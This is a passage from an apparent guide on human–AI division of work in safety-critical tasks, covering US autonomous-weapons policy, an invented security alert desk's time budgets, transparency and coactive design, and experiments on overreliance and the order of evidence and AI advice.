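The main policy for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, they can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and don't have to control it manually. An autonomous weapon, which selects and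 engages targets without further intervention once activated, can therefore comply. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous because of policy alone. Operators of these weapons are assured the choice of targets only while that policy is in force.

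That policy was under revision in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September. By mid-September there was no sign of a published replacement, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 version.

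Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, a human initiates them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true because the doctrine concerns future systems, but they describe different divisions of work between humans and AI.

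International rules on autonomous weapons won't soon settle who decides. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva ended without binding rules. Nearly 100 countries wanted them quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the participants agreed to spend two more years on proposals.

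The invented alert desk probably falls outside both sets of existing rules. Under the AI Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure, and Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities. The company has to decide for itself which choices to reserve for people.

### A reserved decision without time to make it

A rule can require a person to make a decision without leaving them enough time to make it. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, that part of the flight lasts 20 seconds. An operator with a working video link might have time to abort, but could hardly investigate whether the target was the right one.

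Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September congressional hearing where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A recorded approval shows only that someone pressed a button. To judge whether that person decided anything, an assessor needs to know how long the decision takes with the evidence provided, and how long the person had before the action became irreversible. An analyst with 10 minutes in a shift to approve 200 proposed blocks has 3 seconds for each, and so holds the approval authority that defines level 5 in name only.

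Sometimes the designer can give the human more time to decide by having the AI take a temporary action first. For example, the AI might suspend the clerk's session for ten minutes while the analyst decides whether to block the account. This works when the temporary action does little harm and can be undone, but it doesn't work for a missile already approaching a ship.

In that case the person has to decide earlier, as in White's predict-act systems, by setting where, when and against what the system may act. Defenders of such systems can fairly call this human judgment, and Directive 3000.09 allows it. A commander who restricts an air-defence system to one area for one hour has made a consequential choice, though about a class of cases rather than a single one. An accurate allocation would record that a person set the conditions and the machine decided the case, rather than list both as human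 decisions.

### The time budget for the invented shift

The time available also limits how the invented company can divide the work between the analyst and the AI. All figures are invented and continue the example of a 480-minute shift with 200 alerts. In the first design, the AI observes and orients by collecting the records and writing an assessment, and the analyst spends 2 minutes deciding each alert. In the second, the AI also closes 150 alerts that it rates low-risk. The analyst decides the other 50 and audits 15 of the closed ones, spending 4 minutes on each.

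| | No AI | AI observes and orients | AI also closes low-risk alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 200 × 4 = 800 minutes | 200 × 2 = 400 minutes | 50 × 4 = 200 minutes |
| Auditing | None | None | 15 × 4 = 60 minutes |
| Total needed | 800 minutes | 400 minutes | 260 minutes |
| Balance in a 480-minute shift | 320 minutes short | 80 minutes spare | 220 minutes spare |
| Alerts that no person reviews | 80 | 0 | 135 |

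In the first design, the analyst still decides on every alert but no longer sees most of the original evidence. The spare 80 minutes allow 2 extra minutes on each of 40 alerts. For the other 160, the analyst has to rely on the AI's assessment, and can base a decision on a wrong assessment without anyone having looked at the records behind it.

Bursts of alerts also create long backlogs in this design. If 20 alerts arrive in 10 minutes, the analyst clears 5 and has 30 minutes of work waiting. When alerts return to one every 2.4 minutes, each taking 2 minutes, the analyst has only 0.4 minutes in every 2.4 for the backlog and needs another three hours to clear it. With the usual mix of alerts, the second design would recover from the same burst in about 35 minutes. A burst caused by a real intrusion would probably contain fewer low-risk alerts, so recovery would take longer.

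In the second design, no human reviews 135 of the 200 alerts. Without AI, the analyst leaves only 80 unread, but those are whichever arrive late, whereas the AI sets aside alerts that appear low-risk. This is a large improvement if the AI rates risk well, but an intruder who learns what it rates as low-risk could hide among those 135 alerts. The number of such cases the 15 audits would catch depends on how the company draws the sample. The analyst also loses practice on ordinary alerts, which may matter if the AI fails and the analyst has to handle all 200.

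The company can't avoid this choice by giving the hard alerts 4 minutes and the easy ones 2, because that would take 500 minutes, 20 more than the shift has. In the second design, it could use all the spare time for auditing. That would raise the audits from 15 to 70, but 80 alerts would still go unreviewed and the analyst would have no spare time for a burst of alerts.

On these figures, the first design is the safer way to start while nobody knows how often the AI wrongly rates an intrusion as low-risk. The company can compare the AI's ratings with the analyst's decisions on the same alerts. Because the analyst will have seen the AI's assessment, the company also needs to investigate some alerts fully as a check. If it later adopts the second design, it should record who handles each step for the low-risk alerts.

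| Step for low-risk alerts | Who performs it | Who can stop or reverse it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rule for "low-risk" | Security manager | Security manager | Security manager |
| Collect and assess the records | AI | Analyst | Security manager |
| Close the alert | AI | Analyst, who can reopen it | Security manager |
| Audit the sample | Analyst | Security manager | Analyst |
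| Look for later signs that a closure was wrong | AI searches, analyst investigates | Analyst | Security manager for the search, analyst for the investigation |

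## Work out what the operator must know once the AI takes over a stage

Once the invented company has decided who performs each step, it has to redo the list of information needs it drew up for the unaided analyst. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that the division of functions determines the operator's tasks, which in turn determine what the operator has to know.

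For each item on the old list, the designer can ask whether the operator still makes or checks the decision it informs. If so, the item stays on the list, even if the AI has the same information. Otherwise the operator no longer needs it for routine work, but it should remain available, because an operator who takes over from a failed AI needs everything that an operator working without AI needed.

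The designer then adds the information needs that the AI itself creates. *Transparency* is meant to meet these needs. It is the information an AI system gives about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. An operator who has to check the machine needs transparency in this sense. Some engineers use the word for almost the opposite, a machine that works so smoothly that its user forgets it is there, as with a good remote-controlled robot arm. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the first meaning "seeing-into" and the second "seeing-through".

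### When the AI observes

Once the AI collects login records, the analyst no longer needs to know which server holds them or how to search it. The analyst still needs the facts in those records that bear on the decision, but gets them as a summary. The analyst now also needs to know which sources the AI covered, what was missing and how old the data is.

Gaps in the records are dangerous because they look the same as an uneventful night. Suppose, in the invented case, that the backup server's logs stopped arriving at midnight. The screen shows no suspicious activity on that server because the AI found none in the records it received. The analyst therefore needs to see when the last record from each source arrived.

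The age of the data is also harder to judge, because the data now ages before the analyst reads the screen as well as while the analyst decides. If the AI collects account activity every 10 minutes and the analyst takes 2 minutes to decide, the analyst may act on information that is up to 12 minutes old. If the account does something new every 40 minutes on average, as in the invented list for the unaided analyst, the chance that 12-minute-old information is out of date is 1 − e^(−12/40), or about 26 per cent. The company's limit was 5 per cent. The display should give the time of collection, because a clock that updates every second would hide the data's age.

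### When the AI orients

If the AI also interprets the records, the analyst reads a conclusion such as "probable theft, 80 per cent". The analyst still needs to understand the situation well enough to choose a response, and must now also judge the AI's interpretation. To judge it, the analyst needs to know what evidence it is based on, how uncertain it is and which other explanations the AI rejected.

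A percentage alone doesn't show why the AI is uncertain. The evidence may conflict, as when the login came from an unfamiliar country but from the clerk's own laptop, and then the analyst should examine the records. If there is very little evidence, it may be quicker to ring the clerk. The analyst also needs to know how often the AI has been right about similar alerts when it gave a figure near 80 per cent.

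Rejected explanations are useful when the AI reports why it rejected them. If it reports that it ruled out travel because it found no booking, the analyst knows that a privately booked trip would change the answer. A language model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion, so the display should link each reason to records the analyst can open.

### A reported case of lost provenance

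These details can disappear when an assessment passes from one person to the next. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive published on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its request for comment.

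Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes the account CNN's sources gave of a special operations analyst who used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Four sources said the military moved toward intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered AI had helped produce it and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

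According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that standard format as reliable. If the account is right, the format made a chatbot's inference seem as credible as ordinary intelligence work. The readers lacked *provenance*, a record of where a statement came from and what happened to it on the way. They needed to know that a chatbot had inferred what the cargo was, which records it relied on, and whether anyone had checked the inference against those records.

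Labeling the identification as a chatbot's would have given the officials who received it a reason to examine the evidence before aircraft took off. It would not have corrected the mistake, because the analyst knew the source and passed the identification on anyway. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

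The invented alert desk faces the same risk whenever the analyst escalates a case. If the analyst copies "stolen password" from the AI's assessment into the message, the senior team will probably read it as an established fact. The software should label the statement with its source and keep the label when someone copies it. A general note that AI helped with the message is much less useful, because the same note would appear whether the AI corrected a spelling mistake or supplied the claim on which the whole case depends.

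### When the AI decides or acts

An analyst who has to approve the AI's chosen response still needs to know what that response would stop, what it would interrupt, which alternatives the AI compared, and what the AI counted as harm. An AI that recommends isolating the payroll server may have given no weight to the fact that salaries go out in an hour.

Once the AI acts without waiting for approval, the analyst needs to know what it is about to do, how far it has got, what can still be undone and how much time is left to intervene. Suppose the AI isolates a server by refusing new logins, then closing the open connections, then disconnecting the machine from the network. The analyst can reverse the first step in seconds, but closing a connection halfway through a salary transfer may do lasting damage. A countdown should therefore show the time left until the connections close, not until the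 whole procedure ends.

The operator also can't use the whole countdown for judging the case:

time to judge = delay before the action − time to notice − time for a stop command to take effect

In an invented example, the AI waits 60 seconds before isolating a server so that an analyst can veto the action. If the analyst takes 20 seconds to notice the pending action and the veto command takes 15 seconds to work, 25 seconds remain to understand the case. If understanding it takes 30 seconds, the analyst can't make an informed veto in time, however prominent the button is. Once the server is isolated, the analyst also needs to know whether the intrusion stopped.

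### The triage needs before and after

The next table applies these changes to the invented alert desk. The middle column covers the first design from the invented shift, and the last column lists only the further changes in the second design.

| The analyst's need without AI | AI collects and assesses records | AI also closes low-risk alerts |
|---|---|---|
| What the account has done since the login | Drops out of routine reading. New: which records the AI read, their age and any gaps | Returns for the 15 audited alerts |
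| How far this departs from the clerk's usual work and travel plans | Stays. New: the evidence for the AI's rating and the explanations it rejected | New: what would have kept a closed alert open |
| What should appear next if this is theft, and what if it is travel | Stays | New: whether any of it has appeared since the closure |
| Where an intruder could get to within 30 minutes, and what work would stop | Stays. New: which routes the AI considered | No change |
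| Other open alerts on the same account or machine | Drops out of routine searching | New: closed alerts on the same account or machine |
| Whether the alerts belong to one intrusion | Stays. New: why the AI grouped or separated them | No change |
| Open connections, dependent services, free senior staff, and likely spread before they can start | All four stay | No change |
| None | New: the kinds of alert the AI gets wrong, and recent changes to the AI | New: how long a wrong closure can stand before it does harm |

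In the first design, only two of the ten original needs disappear from routine work, and the AI creates new ones in five rows. The analyst collects much less information but still has to understand nearly as much. In the second design, most of the new needs concern alerts that nobody has open, so putting the information on those alerts' own pages would help little. The system has to bring it to the analyst, for example by reopening a closed alert when a related one arrives.

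### Coactive design

The table above came from going through the stages one at a time. Matthew Johnson and colleagues describe a more systematic method, coactive design, in *Coactive Design* (2014), a paper on robots and people working together. The method starts from *interdependence*, the ways each party's work relies on the other's, and derives three kinds of requirement from it: each party must be able to observe the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other where the work calls for it.

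The designer breaks the work into tasks and lists the capacities each task requires, such as reading a certain record. For each capacity, the designer then rates different team arrangements, in which one party performs the work and the other supports it. The performer may be able to do all of the work reliably, do all of it with some errors, contribute but need help, or be unable to do it. The supporter may make the work faster, make it more reliable, be essential to it, or be unable to help. Johnson and colleagues give each rating a colour so that weak points are easy to see.

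If the performer can't manage without help, the dependence is "hard", and the design fails unless it supports that help. If help would only improve the result, the dependence is "soft". Designers easily overlook soft dependence because the system usually works without it. The example below applies the method to the invented task of finding out whether the payroll clerk is travelling and suspending the session if not.

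| Capacity | If the AI performs | If the analyst performs | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read login and travel records | AI can, with some errors; the analyst can make it more reliable | Analyst can; the AI can make it faster | Analyst can observe which records the AI read and which were missing |
| Ask the clerk | AI cannot; the analyst's help is essential | Analyst can; the AI cannot help | AI can request the call, and the analyst can enter the answer |
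| Suspend the session | AI can, with some errors; the analyst can make it more reliable | Analyst can; the AI can make it faster | Analyst can predict when the AI will act, and can stop or postpone it |

The second row shows that the AI has to receive the clerk's answer, a requirement that a list of the analyst's needs would miss. Coactive design covers information in both directions and leads to controls as well as displays. After choosing a mechanism for each requirement, the designer goes back through the table, because a new mechanism can create new dependence. For instance, if a button postpones the suspension, someone has to notice when the postponement ends.

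The method addresses much of Dekker and Woods's complaint that allocation charts ignore teamwork. But its results depend on accurate ratings, and the rating "can, with some errors" covers both an AI that fails once a year and one that fails every hour. The method also lacks experimental support. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published up to January 2021 and found none on coactive design that met their criteria.

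### The situation awareness-based transparency model

Coactive design identifies where one party needs to see into the other's work. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a more detailed model of what to show there. It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to an *agent*, meaning a machine that pursues a goal with some independence.

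At level 1, the operator can see the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts, with the uncertainty and the chance of failure. One experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues applied the model to a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The display showed the robot's remaining resources at level 1, its priorities in following the squad at level 2, and the effect on its future resources at level 3. It also showed how uncertain this information was.

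A level 1 display would show that the AI proposes blocking the clerk's account and has read the records up to 03:04. A level 2 display would add that the login came from a new country, that Monday's phishing message reached the clerk and that the AI found no travel booking. A level 3 display would add that the AI predicts an attempt on the backup server within 30 minutes if nobody blocks the account, and that this forecast assumes a password was stolen, which the AI has not confirmed.

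The levels describe what the display shows, not what the operator understands. An analyst can read a forecast without understanding it, and can sometimes anticipate the next step from level 1 alone. Van de Merwe and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that researchers using the model in experiments differed on which information belonged at which level. Specifying "level 2 transparency" is therefore too vague, and the designer should list the actual items. Coactive design and Chen's levels seem to work best together. The designer can use coactive design to find where the operator and AI depend on each other, then use Chen's levels as a checklist at each of those points.

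### What seventeen experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues started from 1,714 search results and kept 17 experimental studies that compared lower and higher transparency in safety-critical work. Eight of the 17 studies used Chen's model. About half of the 17 were military studies, mostly of people managing unmanned vehicles. The results varied with the operator's role.

| Operator's role | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
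|---|---|---|
| Responds to the AI's proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones; no change in workload; mixed effect on speed |
| Supervises and can step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with better or unchanged awareness; workload usually lower, but higher in one study |
| Only monitors | 6 | Unclear; few measured performance |

The first row is closest to the invented first design. Three of the four studies in that group that measured the quality of acceptance found that it improved. However, one study of airline pilots found that they checked proposed diversions less when the planner was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the explanation gives pilots good grounds for confidence, but an explanation that only sounds plausible makes overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output, more likely.

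The most informative results for skilled operators come from Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room staff. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it was controlling, and operators also had additional displays and spoken messages. Operators responded faster, detected more deviations and reported less workload. Self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained both what had failed and why.

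The third experiment used an agent that started up the whole plant by itself, with information about the agent on two separate displays. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations and checked less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the new displays drew their attention. This experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and the layout, so we can't tell which was responsible. The result is still a good reason for the alert desk to show the AI's evidence beside the alert rather than in a separate "AI activity" window.

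Extra information can also be redundant. In another study, a robot reported what it had seen and how it was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve awareness, presumably because the purpose was obvious.

This evidence supports transparency in general more strongly than it supports any particular list of items. Every study compared less information with more, usually by adding one level to another, so the designs can't show whether a forecast would have worked without the reasoning. Twelve studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Reporting was too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an overall effect. Two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, had also found inconsistent results.

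### Learning about the AI before the shift

Operators can learn some of what they need to know before they start work. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this with 60 people, nearly all regular video game players from a university. Each participant flew one simulated aircraft while an agent flew another, and together they had to identify targets and any weapons the targets carried. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

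Twenty participants read a six-page document on the agent's strengths, weaknesses and decision rules. Another 20 practised with it for one round, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. All three groups then played four rounds of four minutes. Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 for the control group. Both prepared groups did somewhat better on a three-question quiz about the agent's behaviour (about 1.85 correct answers against 1.50), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

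Preparation changed how people divided the work. Both prepared groups were more likely to send the agent after weapons, especially in the first two rounds, though the control group partly caught up later. Readers of the document often gave all the dangerous work to the agent. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, which required the human to take some risk too. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but they reported more effort, more frustration and a weaker understanding of its internal processes.

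In interviews, 23 participants said it helped to know how the agent made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during play. This suggests the alert desk should tell the analyst "the AI often mistakes travel for theft" and leave out the scoring equation. Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, although they did not test the combination.

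Situation awareness was similar in all three groups, but the questions measuring it covered only where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken, so they could not show whether any group better understood what the agent would do next. The agent also followed fixed rules. If an AI changed with each software update, both the document and the practice would go out of date.

### What people believe they need

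In *Modeling perceived information needs in human-AI teams*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed people, asking them to imagine working in a team with an AI and to respond to different kinds of information it might share, such as explanations, offers of back-up, information about the situation and help with remembering what the team knew. The researchers found that information about the situation and help with memory had the strongest effect on attitudes and on how well people thought the team would share its understanding. Much of this effect came from changes in how people felt about the AI as a teammate.

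Bowers and colleagues' participants, by contrast, most often valued knowing how the agent made decisions. They had just spent four rounds trying to coordinate with a real agent, while the survey concerned hypothetical teams. People may not realize how much they need to know about a machine's reasoning until it does something unexpected. The survey can help designers predict which features operators will welcome, but a feature that makes people like an AI could also make them trust its mistakes. Trials on recorded cases with an item removed are better evidence of what belongs on the list.

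### Whether more information means more work

One objection is that the company brought in the AI to save the analyst time and is now giving the analyst more to read. The extra reading does take time and effort. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people looked at the display longer when it contained more information about the agent. In another, participants reported a higher workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text.

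Those were the only two studies in the review that found an increase in workload, and the others that reported a workload result found no change or a reduction. This is probably because operators who lack information have to search for it, remember it or guess. An item that takes 12 seconds to read on every alert (the invented figure used earlier) saves time overall if it spares the analyst a 2-minute search in more than one alert in ten. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the decisions.

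The layout of the information also matters. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe how a ship's anti-collision system could draw boxes around the objects it has detected, mark those that pose a risk and highlight the best route, all on the same picture. The navigator would see the system's interpretation while looking at the sea traffic, without having to read a separate report.

A designer still has to add up the reading time. In the invented first design, the analyst needs 400 of the shift's 480 minutes. Reading all five new entries in the middle column of the table on each of the 200 alerts, at 12 seconds per entry, would add 200 minutes, and the analyst would run out of time again. One entry, the kinds of alert the AI gets wrong, changes slowly, so the analyst can learn it before the shift. The evidence for the AI's rating belongs on every alert and takes 40 minutes. The other three entries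 could appear only when something is unusual, such as a missing source. If that happens on 40 alerts, they add 24 minutes, for a total of 464 minutes.

This time saving depends on the system detecting anything unusual. If the AI doesn't detect that a log is missing, no warning appears, and the alert looks like one with complete evidence. The analyst could use the remaining 16 minutes to open the original records of four alerts that carried no warning, at 4 minutes each, but would then have no time left for a burst of alerts. The company still has to choose whether the analyst sees the AI's rating before or after looking at the evidence.

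## Choose when the operator sees the evidence and the AI's advice

An analyst who reads "probable theft, 80 per cent" before opening the clerk's records will probably read those records differently from one who opens them first. Psychologists call this effect of a first answer on later judgment *anchoring*. It can help the analyst reach the right conclusion sooner if the first answer is right, but the analyst can't tell whether it is right before reading the records.

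In a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made an estimate after seeing background information and a number, the anchor. The anchor influenced estimates whether it came before or after the information, but less when it came after. The experimenters divided the estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, these scores would correspond to estimates of 149 and 132. The anchors were not AI advice, so these figures can't be used to predict the size of the effect on an alert desk.

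A designer can choose among four arrangements. The times below are invented and build on the first design, in which the analyst spends 2 minutes on the facts of each alert and 12 seconds on the evidence for the AI's rating. Reading and responding to a rating without its evidence takes 15 seconds. Recording a judgment takes 5 seconds. The analyst disagrees with the AI on one alert in ten and needs another minute to settle each disagreement, so recording judgments and settling disagreements together add an average of 11 seconds per alert.

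| Arrangement | What the analyst does, in order | Time per alert | Time for 200 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | Reads the rating, decides | 15 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Advice with an explanation | Reads the rating and its reason, decides | 27 seconds | 90 minutes |
| Evidence before advice | Reads the facts, then the rating and its reason, decides | 132 seconds | 440 minutes |
| Own judgment before advice | Reads the facts, records a judgment, reads the rating and its reason, decides | 143 seconds | 477 minutes |

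The analyst spends most of the extra time reading the facts. Moving the rating from the top of the page to the bottom adds no reading, but it may still slow the analyst down, because people who already have an answer can stop reading early. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure decided significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice before deciding than when they saw it after.

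An analyst who sees only the AI's advice has no evidence to counter its anchoring effect. Adding an explanation doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, an analyst can check "The login came from a new country" in seconds, but would have to redo the analysis to check "The activity resembles credential theft."

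Showing the evidence first works only if nothing reveals the AI's advice beforehand. An analyst working through a queue sorted by risk already knows roughly how the AI rated each alert. A summary can also suggest an answer without stating it, for example by mentioning the unfamiliar country but not the familiar laptop.

### The Mars-landing experiment

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether seeing the background to a decision helps people use an AI adviser. They recruited 90 people online for each of two phases. Each participant played a spacecraft commander in Mars orbit who had to approve or abort a probe's landing. The adviser was right every time in phase 1. In phase 2 it was right in 60 per cent of cases and failed in particular weather conditions, which the experimenters did not disclose.

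One group in each phase received no context. The other participants first viewed three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, and some also answered a question about each screen. They judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, then learned the AI's judgment, which was always correct.

All participants then saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, showing measures such as speed, heating and acceleration. Some only looked at the charts, while others also had to mark each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. After six practice rounds, each participant completed ten landings.

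In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if context had no effect.

| Measure | AI right in 100% of cases | AI right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement with the AI, without context | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Initial agreement with the AI, with context | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect of context on initial agreement | Clear (*p* = 0.0001) | Not significant (*p* = 0.21) |
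| Final agreement, all cases | About 90% at every level of context | No significant effect of context (*p* = 0.08) |
| Final agreement when the AI was wrong | Not applicable | Fell towards 40% with more context (*p* = 0.0006) |
| Trust in the AI's ability | Little difference | Slightly lower with context, not significant (*p* = 0.48) |
| Workload with context | More effort, less frustration | More effort and mental demand, no significant change in frustration |

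When the AI was always right, context improved people's initial judgments, but participants with and without context performed about equally well after seeing the advice. Those without context changed their minds more often, which Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh called overreliance in their first report of this phase, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. That can't be right, because the AI never gave wrong advice. The 2023 paper more reasonably allows that agreeing with the AI may have been good behaviour.

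Phase 2 is the real test, but its figures for overall agreement can mislead. The AI was right in 60 per cent of cases, so a participant who agreed with it 60 per cent of the time may have found all its errors, or may have agreed at random and been right only 52 per cent of the time. The results for cases where the AI was wrong are much more informative. Participants who had context did clearly better in those cases, but still accepted roughly two in five wrong recommendations.

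Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context helped people recognize the AI's *error boundary*, the conditions under which it fails. They infer this from the lower agreement with the AI when it was wrong, but they did not ask participants to predict its failures. A participant who aborted because they saw a dust storm would produce the same result without having learned anything about the AI.

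The data also do not support the abstract's claim that context calibrated people's trust, since context had no significant effect on trust in either phase. The claim appears again in the abstract of the journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*.

The workload results are clearer. *F* values compare variation between groups with variation within them, and with this many participants, a value above about 3.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. In phase 2, the values were 3.6 for effort and 6.5 for mental demand, but below 1 for both frustration and how well people thought they had done. Having to mark the charts tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, but it had no significant effect on agreement in either phase.

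Srivastava and colleagues had every group record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their experiment therefore compares more evidence with less and doesn't test the order of evidence and advice, although they present their technique as a way of ordering information. The groups with context also saw the AI's correct verdict on the conditions before they saw the charts, so some of their advantage may have come from that hint.

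The participants were novices with no time limit. The experimenters scripted the AI's answers and chose errors that novices could detect. An analyst has more experience but perhaps only 2 minutes, and has to catch errors that nobody selected to be detectable. The result is a reason to show context on the alert desk, but the effect there will probably differ in size.

### Context compared with explanations

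Two of the same researchers, Srivastava and Feigh, later compared context with explanations directly in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024). They used the same landing task and the adviser that was right 60 per cent of the time. The explanation was one sentence naming the charts behind the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the sentence cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so a careful reader had a chance to notice the error.

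Participants given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision in about 70 per cent of landings. Those given one or both did so in about 80 per cent, with no significant differences among the three groups. People who had only the explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often than people with context. Srivastava and Feigh take this as evidence that context is better at reducing overreliance.

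That conclusion seems too strong. The difference was small, and the published test compares all four groups at once, so it doesn't establish a difference between context and explanation. The test's reported *p* value, below 0.0001, also doesn't fit the other figures in the table, which imply about 0.02. The data for the groups with context alone and with neither aid came from the earlier experiments, so the four groups weren't tested together. The results do show that a short explanation can be about as useful as three screens of context when the error is visible in the explanation.

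The time results are of limited use. The paper gives a time of roughly 3 seconds without either aid, which is probably a misprint because it is hardly enough to read six charts. More information lengthened the task, but most of the added time came from marking the charts.

Experiments with airline pilots suggest a way to give evidence first without slowing people down. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) reviews a study of pilots choosing where to divert a flight. One version of the system recommended an airport, while another kept a table of nearby airports up to date and highlighted possible problems at each. The table led to less overreliance than the recommendation, and decisions took about as long. Pilots decided faster only when they had both, apparently because they had already followed the situation and didn't have to work backwards from the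 recommendation.

The equivalent on the alert desk would be a running view of the payroll accounts, with missing logs and unusual logins marked. The analyst could follow it between alerts and would then know part of the evidence before the rating appeared.

### Making the operator answer first

Operators can skim the evidence and wait for the AI's rating. *Cognitive forcing* prevents this by interrupting the decision so that they have to think. Doctors used techniques such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before researchers applied the idea to AI advice.

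*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. Some had no AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion and explanation, with or without its confidence. The other three groups used forcing designs: one group answered before seeing the suggestion, one waited 30 seconds for it, and one had to click to see it.

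The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the immediate explanations but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). This result is for the forcing designs as a group, so it doesn't show that answering first reduced overreliance.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants moved on average about halfway from their own first assessment to the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible if both assessments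 are imperfect, but it shows that advice still influences people who have already formed their own answer.

A randomized trial with clinicians gives the best reason for caution about requiring every operator to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosing cases scored an average of 75 per cent with conventional resources only, 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82 per cent when they saw it after giving their own. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

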